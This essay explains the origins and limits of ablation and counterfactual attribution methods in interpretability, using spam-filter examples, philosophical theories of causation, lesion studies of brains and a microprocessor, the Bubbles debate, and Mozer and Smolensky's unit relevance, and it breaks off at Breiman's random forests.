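# Ablation and counterfactual attribution: where the methods came from and what they show about a model's mechanism

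## What an ablation score measures and what it is used to claim

Ablation and counterfactual attribution are methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output. A researcher removes or changes part of an input, runs the model again and compares the new output with the original. If covering one corner of a photograph lowers an image classifier's confidence in the label "dog", the corner mattered to that output in some sense, and much of the literature on these methods is a debate about which sense.

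The usual notation treats the model as a function *f*. It takes an input *x* with parts *x*₁ to *x*_d, such as the words of a message or the pixels of an image, and returns an output *f*(*x*), often a single number like the probability of "dog". The ablation score of part *i* is then

*a*_i = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with part *i* replaced).

An attribution score is a number assigned to one part of an input and intended to express how much that part contributed to the output. Ablation calculates the score by removing the part and measuring how much the output drops. If an image classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a whole photograph and 0.6 with one corner covered, the corner scores 0.3. A negative score means that the part was lowering the output. Scoring every part takes one run of the model on the original input and one more for each part.

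The formula uses "replaced" rather than "removed" because most models cannot run with part of their input missing. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that removing an input therefore requires a convention for what removal means. That convention is the replacement rule, such as substituting black pixels, a blur, an average value, or a sample from other data. Different rules can give the same part different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), concludes that every attribution method involves such choices and that a score has meaning only relative to them.

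The altered input is a counterfactual input, an actual input changed to find out what the model would have done instead. Some researchers use "counterfactual" only for changes that also change the correct answer, but in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) considers that restriction too narrow. The wider sense is the useful one here, since blacking out a corner of a photograph of a dog need not change the correct answer.

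### Two spam filters

Text makes a convenient first example because we can simply delete a word. Suppose two spam filters each output 1 to flag a message and 0 to let it through. The first flags any message that contains "prize" or "winner", and the second flags only messages that contain both words. Both filters receive the message "Every winner gets a prize".

| Message | Output of the OR filter | Output of the AND filter |
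|---|---|---|
| Both words present | 1 | 1 |
| "prize" deleted | 1 | 0 |
| "winner" deleted | 1 | 0 |
| Both deleted | 0 | 0 |

For the OR filter, each word scores 1 − 1 = 0. For the AND filter, each scores 1 − 0 = 1.

In the OR filter's scores, "prize" and "winner" are level with "every" and "gets", which the filter ignores. But deleting "prize" and "winner" together shows that they are the whole reason for the flag. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each is enough by itself to produce the output. Mueller illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so a method that removes one cause at a time gives the odd result that neither rock broke it.

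The AND filter has the opposite trouble, joint dependence. The flag needs both words, so each deletion undoes it and each word gets full credit. The scores add up to 2, although no deletion can move the output by more than 1. They are not shares of anything. (Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over every order of adding the words, give each word one half in both filters.)

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) provides terms for this difference. In the AND filter, each word is a but-for cause because removing it removes the flag. In the OR filter, neither word is a but-for cause, but each is still an actual cause because the flag depends on it when the other word is absent. Deleting one word at a time finds but-for causes and misses other actual causes. It also doesn't test whether a word is sufficient to raise a flag. For example,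 "prize" scores 1 in the AND filter even though it can't raise a flag alone, and 0 in the OR filter even though it can.

Both filters are ordinary, and both violate the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies this assumption behind the use of heat maps as explanations.

### One message or many, inputs or internal parts

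All of these scores are local, meaning they apply to one message. For the message "Claim your prize", the results swap, and "prize" scores 1 in the OR filter and 0 in the AND filter, which doesn't flag the message with or without that word.

A global score covers a whole dataset. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages, 10 contain both words, 40 contain only "prize", 50 contain only "winner" and 900 contain neither. Deleting "prize" wherever it occurs changes the OR filter's output on 40 messages, an average of 0.04 per message, and the AND filter's output on 10, an average of 0.01. The average effect of "prize" is therefore four times as large in the OR filter, even though in the original message it scored 0 there and 1 in the AND filter. Both sets of scores are correct, but they aren't interchangeable. Many global methods also measure something other than the change in output. Covert and colleagues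 describe several that measure how much the model's accuracy falls when an input is removed. An input that the model uses without becoming more accurate can score close to zero on that measure.

The subtraction used in input ablation also works on the model itself. Internal ablation keeps the input fixed and edits the model as it runs, for instance by setting one neuron's activation to zero. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring inputs and internal components share techniques and differ mainly in what they are applied to.

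They share the OR filter's problem too. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a unit that responds to the difference between function words, such as "the" and "of", and content words. Ablating that unit changed the model's next-token predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a measure of prediction error), which is negligible. But the distinction did affect the predictions. Many units carried it, and removing the direction in the network's activations that they shared did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. Mueller expects this sort of redundancy to be common in neural networks, where a single layer holds many neurons with similar effects. He also concedes that, when he wrote, strict overdetermination had not yet been found in large language models. More often, causes in a network add up, so removing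 any one of them has at least some effect.

### Three claims from one score

Suppose a part of an input has a large ablation score. People use that one number to support three claims:

- The edit claim: the output changes under this edit.
- The reliance claim: the model relies on this input in ordinary operation.
- The mechanism claim: the model computes its output in this way.

The edit claim is hardly open to dispute, because anyone with the model, the input and the replacement rule can rerun the experiment and check the subtraction. The dispute is about whether the result also supports claims about reliance and mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which researchers alter a language model's activations at some layer and the model starts refusing requests. They can then claim that intervening there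 changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

Inferring reliance from an ablation score can go wrong in both directions. In the OR filter example, a word that the filter does use gets a score of 0. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error. An image model correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", but the label flips to "healthy" when regions unrelated to the tumor are blacked out and the tumor is left visible. The edit claim is true, since blacking out those regions changes the output, but this doesn't show that the model normally recognises tumors by the tissue around them. The more likely explanation is that masking turns the scan into an off-distribution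 input, one unlike those the model was trained on. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" in particular, even when the experimenters spared the central patches, where a tumor was most likely to be. A simple linear correction to the output scores reduced this bias without changing the model, which suggests that much of the evidence for the tumor had survived the masking.

One response is to ban such inputs. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) holds that a score is valid only if the data that the model meets in operation support it, and that synthetic inputs invalidate it. But this ban can remove the evidence needed to tell which feature a model depends on. Suppose that "prize" and "winner" always arrive together in real mail and that a third filter checks for "prize" alone. Real mail cannot show which of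 the two words the filter checks for, but one artificial message with "winner" deleted can. That message is irrelevant to predicting how the filter will treat the usual kind of mail, but without inspecting the program, only such artificial messages can show which word the filter depends on. Part of the disagreement over reliance is therefore about which of these two purposes an attribution score is meant to serve.

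The mechanism claim goes further because it describes what happens between input and output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that philosophers have broadly adopted: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities, interactions and organisation are responsible for it. For a model, that means the internal parts, what each does, and how they fit together to turn input into output. Networks and programs can compute the same function with different internals. For example, an OR filter might stop at the first forbidden word, or it might count them all and check whether the total exceeds zero, and no deletion from a message would reveal which method it uses.

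*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that pixels can restore a model's answer largely through a different computation from the one that first produced it. A common test of attribution maps reveals an image's pixels on a blank background, highest-ranked first, and records how quickly the model's confidence in its original answer returns. Zhang and McMillan built an optimiser to search directly for rankings that score well on this test, and it outscored every established method they compared. They then identified the internal channels that supported the model's answer on the untouched image by switching channels off, the most damaging first, until the model's confidence had at least halved. With those channels disabled, the optimised rankings kept 79 percent of their score on one network and 82 percent on another, while most of the other methods tested this way kept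 between 36 and 46 percent. The optimised pixels therefore controlled the output largely by a route the model had not used for the original image, and their high score on the output test did not establish which route it had used. Producing so stark a case took deliberate optimisation, and Zhang and McMillan caution that their measures rank methods but do not certify any of them.

An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches how the model reaches its output. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, a heat map that highlights a dog's face is plausible even if the classifier didn't use the face.

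Not everyone uses "faithful" that strictly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. By that test, "it flags any message with either word" is a perfect explanation of the OR filter, whether the program stops at the first match or counts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same internal steps. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests of the explanations language models write for their own answers measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they examine only outputs.

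Even researchers who study model internals often infer a mechanism from their evidence without stating the assumptions this requires. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers from that field and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would single out the proposed mechanism. Five presented a measure such as faithfulness or completeness as causal support without separating it from those assumptions. Only two kept the measure and the assumptions clearly apart, and the main purpose of both was to criticise the methods. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, and a single coder classified them, so the counts do not give a rate for the field.

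## Removal as a test of cause in philosophy, brain research and engineering

People inferred causes from removals long before machine learning, and philosophers had already worked out much of what the inference assumes. John Stuart Mill gave it its standard form in *A System of Logic* (1843) and called it the Method of Difference. The method compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. If the phenomenon occurs only when that circumstance is present, then the circumstance is the phenomenon's effect, its cause or, in Mill's phrase, "an indispensable part of the cause". An experimenter who deliberately removes the circumstance can rule out that it was merely an effect.

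By this rule, "prize" and "winner" are both indispensable parts of the cause of the AND filter's flag. A cause can have more than one indispensable part.

Mill preferred the Method of Difference to the Method of Agreement, which looks for the one circumstance that all cases of a phenomenon share. The Method of Agreement can mislead because the same effect can have different causes. Even if two extremely generous people shared just one circumstance in their upbringing, it might have nothing to do with their generosity, since people become generous in many ways. The Method of Difference avoids this problem. If B and C together give *b* and *c*, and adding A gives *a* as well, then A helped to produce *a* on this occasion, even if other things produce it on other occasions.

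That guarantee holds only when the removal changes the outcome. Removing either word alone from the OR filter doesn't, so the phenomenon occurs with or without the word and Mill's rule doesn't apply. His reasoning therefore supports calling something a cause when its ablation score is large much better than it supports ruling it out as a cause when its score is zero.

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to find two cases that differ in only one respect. A patient with a brain injury and one without will also differ in age, education and many other respects. An experimenter can get much closer with a computer program by running it twice on inputs that differ by one word. Even then, it can be unclear whether only one thing has changed. For example, blacking out the corner of a photograph removes what was there but also adds a black square.

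### Backup causes

In the OR filter's case, two causes are present and either is enough to produce the effect. A different problem arises when one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, calls the backup a preempted potential cause. Removing the real cause then doesn't prevent the effect.

David Lewis based his theory of causation on Hume's remark that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. Philosophers had been wary of basing an analysis on such "would have" statements because nobody had said exactly when they are true. Lewis's answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, ranked by their overall similarity to the actual world. "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but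 not C. It is also trivially true if A is impossible. When two events *c* and *e* both happened, *e* causally depends on *c* if *e* would not have happened without *c*.

An ablation score tests for this kind of dependence. Lewis deliberately left the ranking of worlds somewhat vague and accepted that this makes causation vague too, but someone running an ablation has to be specific. The replacement rule determines which altered photograph counts as "the photograph without that corner", and it may not be the one most like the original.

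On Lewis's account, *c* causes *e* if a chain of causal dependences leads from *c* to *e*, even when *e* doesn't depend on *c* directly. In another version of the Suzy and Billy case, Billy throws his rock only if Suzy doesn't throw hers. Suzy throws, Billy puts his rock down, and the bottle shatters. It would have shattered without her throw, because Billy would have thrown. But once her rock is in the air and Billy has given up, the shattering depends on the rock's flight, and the flight depends on her throw, so Lewis counts her throw as a cause.

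If Suzy and Billy both throw, and Suzy's rock arrives a moment before Billy's, the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight, because his rock is on its way the whole time. No chain of dependence then links her throw to the shattering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how the 1973 theory treats preemption led Lewis to revise it fairly radically. But *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999) calls the failure of the simplest counterfactual analysis a "widely accepted dogma" and argues that the debate over how to replace that analysis was premature.

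The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl approached the problem by writing down how each event depends on others. For the two rocks, three equations are enough:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

In the simplest version of their definition, which Halpern published in 2015, *X* is an actual cause of *E* if three conditions hold. First, *X* and *E* both occurred. Second, there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we change *X* while holding those variables at their actual values, *E* does not occur. Third, no smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

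Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the test because, whichever facts we hold fixed, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle when we remove his throw. This agrees with the ordinary judgment that Suzy broke the bottle.

The definition can also separate programs that input ablation cannot, such as the OR filter that stops at the first forbidden word and the one that counts them all. If the filter that stops early reads "Every winner gets a prize" from left to right, "winner" is the cause of the flag and "prize" is a preempted backup that the program never reached. To show this, we delete "winner" while holding fixed the fact that the program never registered a match on "prize", and the flag disappears. In the counting filter the two words together are the cause and each is a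 part of it. (Earlier versions of the definition let the other variables take some values they didn't actually have, and by those versions each word is a cause in its own right.)

But the test required the experimenter to know that a step inside the program existed and to hold it fixed. Investigators can get the right answer about backups from Halpern and Pearl's definition only if they already have the equations, and for an unfamiliar model those equations are a large part of what they are trying to find out.

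### Lesions in brains and in a microprocessor

Neurologists have had to work without the equations, inferring from brain damage that particular regions serve particular functions. In 1861, for example, the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who had lost nearly all his speech and whose autopsy showed damage in the left frontal lobe. Such lesions are poor experiments by Mill's standard, because their shape varies and nobody tested the patient beforehand. Animal experiments allow more control, and optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off, allows more still.

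A lesion can add evidence that a brain region is necessary for a function. A brain scan may show that a region is active during speech, but activity alone doesn't show that speech needs the region. Brown (2014) accepts this point in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, but asks how much knowing that a part is necessary explains. In his parable, neuroscientists who have never seen a computer try to find out how one works. One of them collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with a specific fault in their video output, and finds that the damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for a working display, but she still has no idea how it produces a picture.

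Brown drew on the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the components and draw the circuit. Lazebnik's biologist instead removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios and reports that the radio buzzes without it. Brown tests understanding by asking whether the investigator could rebuild the function from the experimental results, and a list of necessary parts is far from enough for that.

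These are thought experiments, but Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out an actual lesion experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Their subject was the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and other early computers. A team of hobbyists and engineers called Visual6502 had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring accurately enough for a simulation of it to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They then lesioned the simulated chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

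| Result of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The 186 transistors in the second row might seem to be specialized for particular games. If damaging a transistor stops Donkey Kong but not the other games, perhaps it is a Donkey Kong transistor. Neuropsychologists put particular trust in double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first task but not the second and another lesion does the reverse. A transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong and another necessary only for Space Invaders produce that pattern.

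The conclusion is still wrong, and we know this because people designed the chip. No transistor in it is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. If only one of the three games needs a particular transistor, that game probably uses an operation during startup that the other two don't. A fourth game that used the same operation would also fail without that transistor, which is why Jonas and Kording doubt that such findings would generalise to other games.

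The 1,565 harmless lesions need equally careful interpretation. Drawing the first frame is a small part of playing a game, so a transistor used only later would count as having no effect. Jonas and Kording also write of removing transistors, but they forced each one permanently on. This is a replacement rule, and forcing the transistors off could have given different counts.

We also know what a good explanation of this chip looks like, which nobody knows for the brain. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the registers (small internal stores) and arithmetic circuits needed to carry it out. The lesion data are accurate and complete, at least for these games and this kind of damage, but they don't describe this fetch-and-decode cycle. In the terms used earlier, the 3,510 edit claims were sound but did not establish a mechanism claim.

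How much of this applies to brains is debatable. Jonas and Kording note that neurons are noisy and far more varied than transistors, and that evolution doesn't design the way engineers do. In some ways the chip is a better subject for lesions, because it is deterministic, the experimenter can reach every part of it, and it can't reorganise after damage. In a brain, other regions may take over a lost function, acting as a backup cause that starts only after the damage. Localising a function may tell us more in a brain if brain areas are more specialised than transistors, but Jonas and Kording argue that this specialisation may be partly an illusion, since close study of single brain areas has found very mixed responses. They concede that destroying something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, would roughly separate functions, but they don't count knowing where a function is located as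 understanding it.

They also suggest a better experiment, which is more useful than the warning. Each game uses a large part of the processor at once, so it is hard to tell from a failure which operation broke. If the chip ran the same arithmetic operation at every step, researchers could find the circuits for that operation by seeing which damage stopped it. Neuroscientists know that lesions are more informative when the task is narrow, and they try to design such tasks, but isolating a single function in a living brain is extremely difficult.

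### Newell and the word "ablation"

Engineers had meanwhile begun using removal to measure how much a component contributes, rather than to discover a mechanism. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, borrowed the word "ablation" from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems, published the next year. These systems combined many components, and although engineers had designed each one, they couldn't tell how much it contributed to overall performance. Newell proposed removing a component and measuring how well the system performed without it.

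He set the condition that the system must show graceful degradation, meaning that it keeps working, if less well, when a part is missing. Otherwise every ablation gives the same result. In the 6502, for example, removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped everything from working, so the lesion experiment couldn't distinguish a transistor in an adder from one in the clock circuit.

Many AI programs of the period were too brittle to meet the condition. In those cases, researchers could replace a clever component with a crude one, such as replacing a selective search strategy with a search through every option. The program still ran, and the drop in performance measured how much more the clever component contributed than the crude one. Here again, the choice of replacement changes the question, because comparing a strategy with exhaustive search shows how much it adds over that search, not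 how much the program needs a strategy.

A system can also degrade too gracefully. If two components duplicate each other, as the two words do for the OR filter, removing one at a time makes both look useless. Single ablations tell the most about systems between these extremes, in which parts matter but no part is either indispensable or fully covered by another. (Removing several parts together gets round some of this, at the price of many more experiments.)

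Newell's engineers were better placed than a neurologist because they already knew how the components worked. For example, a program will predictably run more slowly without its cache, which stores earlier results for reuse. Removing the cache is useful for finding out whether the program slows down equally on all types of problem and, if it doesn't, what about the problems explains the difference. The engineers can read the code to see what the cache does, so they only need the experiment to measure its contribution. Researchers who ablate part of a brain or a trained neural network often want the same experiment to show what the component does as well, which is a much harder question.

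### Bubbles

Psychologists who study vision have a related problem: they want to know which parts of a picture a person uses to recognise it, and they can't inspect the person's wiring. In 2001 Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced a technique called Bubbles, which turns removal around. Instead of hiding one part of an image, the experimenter hides nearly everything and shows the image through a few small, soft-edged holes at random positions. The viewer says which of two images it is. After many trials with different holes, the experimenter calculates for each location

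*B* = (sum of *W* over correct trials) / (sum of *W* over all trials),

where *W* is the mask's transparency at that location, from 0 for hidden to 1 for fully visible.

If the holes had hard edges, *B* would be the share of correct answers on trials that showed the location. Suppose the left eye of a face is visible on 400 trials and the viewer answers 340 of them correctly, while the chin is visible on another 400 and the viewer answers 220 correctly. *B* would be 0.85 for the eye and 0.55 for the chin, which is barely better than guessing. A bubbles image is a map of these values.

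Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, raised two objections, one mathematical and one experimental. For the mathematics they used a standard simplified observer, the linear amplifier model. This observer has a template *T*, a set of weights, one for each location. It multiplies the image by the template location by location, adds up the products and some random internal noise, and answers "X" if the total reaches a threshold and "Y" if it doesn't. Murray and Gold proved that if the observer has no bias towards either answer, the expected bubbles image is approximately

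E[*B*] = *u* + *v* · *b* ∗ *b* ∗ (*T* ∘ (*I*_X − *I*_Y)).

Here *I*_X and *I*_Y are the two images, *b* is the shape of one bubble, ∗ means blurring, and ∘ means multiplying location by location. The constants *u* and *v* depend on factors such as the observer's accuracy and internal noise.

The formula follows from treating the observer as a classifier of masks. Showing an image through a mask and then applying the template gives the same total as applying a different template, *T* ∘ *I*, to the mask. Each mask is a set of random points blurred into bubbles, which blurs this effective template once. Averaging the masks from trials with a given answer recovers the effective template but blurs it a second time, because the masks are blurred. Correct "X" answers add *T* ∘ *I*_X and correct "Y" answers subtract *T* ∘ *I*_Y, which leaves the difference between the images.

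An older technique, reverse correlation, keeps the whole image in view and adds faint random noise all over it. The experimenter then works out how the noise at each location went along with the answers. For the same linear observer, the resulting classification image is proportional to *T* alone. Made-up numbers for three locations show what separates the techniques, leaving out the constants and the blurring:

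| Location | Template weight | Difference between the images | Classification image | Bubbles image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The observer relies on location 3 as heavily as on location 1, but the two images are identical there. Looking at location 3 can't help the observer answer correctly, so it doesn't appear in the bubbles image. One can calculate the bubbles image from the classification image, but not the reverse. A bubbles image shows which locations help the observer answer correctly, rather than every location the observer uses. Ablation scores based on accuracy also fail to separate what a model uses from what helps it answer correctly.

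All this assumes a linear observer, and people aren't always linear. Murray and Gold reply that Bubbles is superfluous for linear observers, and that nobody had worked out what it measures for others. They give the example of judging whether two short lines are aligned when one of them never moves. The fixed line carries no information about the answer, but it helps the viewer judge the other's position, so it would probably show up in a bubbles image. That contradicts Gosselin and Schyns's rule that Bubbles finds the overlap between the information a viewer uses and the information objectively available.

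The experimental objection is that the fragments may change how people look at faces. Gosselin and Schyns had anticipated this and ran a control experiment in which they showed people whole faces, faces reduced to the regions that Bubbles had marked as helpful, and faces reduced to the remaining regions. People did about as well with the helpful regions as with whole faces, and much worse with the remaining regions.

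Murray and Gold found the control experiment inconclusive. Gosselin and Schyns had equalised the total contrast of the pictures, which gave the helpful regions more contrast when they appeared alone. More importantly, a face may contain several features that are each enough to identify it. A viewer might normally use one or two of them but switch to others when the mask hides those. Bubbles would then mark all of them as helpful, and a face showing all of them would be as easy to recognise as a whole face. The experiment would therefore have given the same result even if the bubbles image misdescribed the viewer's normal strategy.

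To see whether this happens, Murray and Gold used a task that vision researchers had already studied with reverse correlation. The stimulus is four discs, each with a wedge cut out, at the corners of a square. When the wedges face inwards, people see the edges of a square that isn't there, called a Kanizsa square. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look "fat" or "thin", and the viewer says which. In the fragmented condition, all the wedges face down and to the right, and no square appears. In the earlier study, by Gold and colleagues in 2000, all three observers used a single disc to judge the fragmented version. Murray later found the same in five more people.

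Three students then did the task through bubbles, seeing each image for a fifth of a second. The experimenters varied the number of bubbles, which averaged about 30 per trial, to keep accuracy near 71 percent. In the fragmented condition, every student's bubbles image peaked at two or three discs, probably because they used whichever piece happened to be visible. In the version with the illusory square, one student relied on a single disc, whereas observers who saw the intact stimulus had used one or two whole sides. Those observers had also used the empty stretches between the discs, where the illusory edges run. A bubbles image can't show that, because uncovering a blank patch makes the task no easier or harder.

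The sample was only three students, none of whom had taken part in the earlier studies. The discs also differed from the earlier ones in colour, size and angle, though Murray had repeated the earlier result with discs much closer to the new ones. To make the comparison fairer, Murray and Gold used their formula to calculate, from the earlier classification images, the bubbles images those observers should have produced if fragments hadn't changed their strategy. In the fragmented condition, the prediction was one disc.

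Murray and Gold cite a similar result from work on recognising letters. People shown only a narrow band of fine or coarse detail could use whichever band they got, while people shown intact letters used just one band. The features in these experiments are redundant, meaning that any of several would be enough for the task. A test that hides most of them can therefore show what a person is able to use without showing what the person ordinarily uses.

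Gosselin and Schyns replied in *No troubles with bubbles*, and *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (Murray and Gold, 2004) answers their points. According to Murray and Gold, Gosselin and Schyns objected that the linear model is too narrow to set standards for research on how people categorise what they see. Murray and Gold agreed that the model is incomplete, but they considered it a good first approximation and noted that no other rigorous analysis of Bubbles existed.

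Gosselin and Schyns also argued that an experimenter could recover the whole template by using bubbles one pixel wide and dividing the result by the difference between the two images. At location 3 in the table, this means dividing by zero. People demonstrably use fixed landmarks and illusory edges, which is evidence against Gosselin and Schyns's claim that such locations don't matter in any interesting case. Places where the images differ only slightly are nearly as bad. If the difference is 0.001, a measurement error of 0.01 becomes an error of 10.

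Gosselin and Schyns answered the charge that fragments change strategies with a face-identification experiment in which Bubbles and reverse correlation gave roughly similar results. Murray and Gold thought that Gosselin and Schyns had calculated the classification image wrongly, and added that finding one task in which strategies stay the same doesn't refute the evidence that they change in another. This seems right, but it also limits Murray and Gold's own case. A single task shows that fragments can change strategies but not how often they do, and the problem may well be less common with faces than with Kanizsa squares.

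Gosselin and Schyns further pointed out that people are used to seeing things partly hidden. Murray and Gold replied that everyday objects usually hide one large, continuous piece of whatever is behind them, and that nobody normally recognises a face through 25 small holes. (Whether a masked image is similarly strange to a machine-learning model is a question for the choice of replacement rule.)

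By the end, the two sides agreed more about how to improve the method than about what was wrong with it. In another of their new tests, Gosselin and Schyns had used between 400 and 700 tiny bubbles, where earlier experiments had used about 25. Murray and Gold objected that this didn't vindicate Bubbles as people had practised it, but they liked the change. With so many holes, part of every sizeable region is visible on every trial, so the viewer has less reason to switch from one feature to another. Murray and Gold had themselves proposed going further and hiding nothing, with the mask varying the contrast of each pixel by around 10 percent. They calculated that this would recover the same information about a linear observer as the original bubbles.

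## Removing one input or unit at a time in neural networks

Newell's engineers removed components designed for a purpose, but nobody designs the individual units of a neural network. Training starts from random connection strengths and adjusts them until the outputs are correct, and afterwards it is hard to say what any one unit is for. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, wrote that looking inside such a network, as inside a brain, reveals only "a big pile of goo". They proposed removing units to find out which ones matter.

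It would be easier to look at the connections, since a unit with strong outgoing connections seems likely to be important. Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons why it might not be. Its effects on other units may cancel out. The units it feeds may already be close to their maximum or minimum, so that more input hardly moves them, or they may have only weak connections to the rest of the network. The unit's own activity may also barely vary, in which case a constant could replace it. They therefore defined the relevance of unit *i* as

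ρ_i = *E*(without unit *i*) − *E*(with unit *i*),

where *E* is the network's error on its training examples. This is an ablation score with the subtraction reversed, because error rises when performance falls. The definition covers both input units and hidden units, which lie between the input and the output.

### A gate on every unit

Measuring relevance directly is slow. With 1,000 units and 10,000 training examples, it takes ten million runs of the network. Mozer and Smolensky found a shortcut by imagining a gate on each unit. If *o*_i is the activity of unit *i* and *w*_ji is the strength of its connection to unit *j*, then

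*o*_j = *f*(Σ_i *w*_ji α_i *o*_i),

where *f* is an S-shaped function and α_i is the gate. A gate at 1 leaves the unit alone and a gate at 0 removes it, so ρ_i = *E*(α_i = 0) − *E*(α_i = 1).

Now suppose we close the gate slightly, from 1 to γ. The ratio

(*E*(α_i = γ) − *E*(α_i = 1)) / (γ − 1)

approaches the derivative ∂*E*/∂α_i as γ approaches 1. Mozer and Smolensky assumed that the ratio stays roughly the same all the way down to γ = 0. The denominator is then −1, which gives

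ρ_i ≈ −∂*E*/∂α_i, evaluated at α_i = 1.

Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the connections during training, can compute these derivatives for all the units at once without changing any of the gates.

The shortcut works only if the error changes in roughly a straight line as the gate closes, and one of Mozer and Smolensky's experiments shows how it can fail. A network with four inputs had to switch on if A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, and another learned the exception. The rule unit matters more, since a network without the exception unit still gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right. But with squared error, the usual measure in training, the estimate was slightly lower for the rule unit (0.029) than for the exception unit (0.033). Squared error is almost flat when an output is almost correct, so its slope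 is a poor guide to the damage from removing a unit whose cases the network has learned well. With absolute error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

### Relevance against connection strength

In the cue salience experiment, Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on ten examples with four inputs. Each input correlated with the correct output to a different degree, and input A alone was enough to get every answer right. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

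| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Connection strength | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The connection strengths follow the correlations, whereas relevance singles out A. Mozer and Smolensky concluded that the connections merely reflect the statistics of the training examples, while relevance shows what a unit does for the network. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, more than ten times the estimated increase, but they needed only the order of the estimates to choose which unit to remove next.

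Their conclusion holds for error on the training examples. But input B still has a sizeable connection to the hidden unit, so it affects the sum that reaches that unit and might change the answer on an unfamiliar input. Like a bubbles image, relevance shows what helps the network answer correctly, and the network may respond to more than that.

Mozer and Smolensky tested repeated removal on the train problem, in which a network sorts drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound using seven features. Either of two pairs of features is sufficient: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. Six of the seven features are partly correlated with the answer, and an ordinary trained network used nearly all of them. Mozer and Smolensky removed the least relevant input, retrained the network, and repeated this until only two inputs remained. In all 100 runs, those two were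 one of the sufficient pairs. Random removal would succeed 9.5 percent of the time, because 2 of the 21 possible pairs are sufficient, and the other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50 to 90 percent of runs.

This result is strong evidence about the task but weaker evidence about the original network. The original network used nearly all seven features, while the trimmed one had to be retrained to follow its simple rule. Mozer and Smolensky said they wanted such a replacement, and suggested that a simple network that is right 95 percent of the time may be preferable to a complex one that is always right. They were also surprised at how easily networks recovered from a removal. Even without retraining, a network that had lost a hidden unit often still met their performance standard, so a low relevance score could again be a sign of redundancy.

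### Shuffling a variable

In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) faced a similar problem with a different kind of model. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the data. A single tree is easy to read, but Breiman called a whole forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretations of its mechanism.

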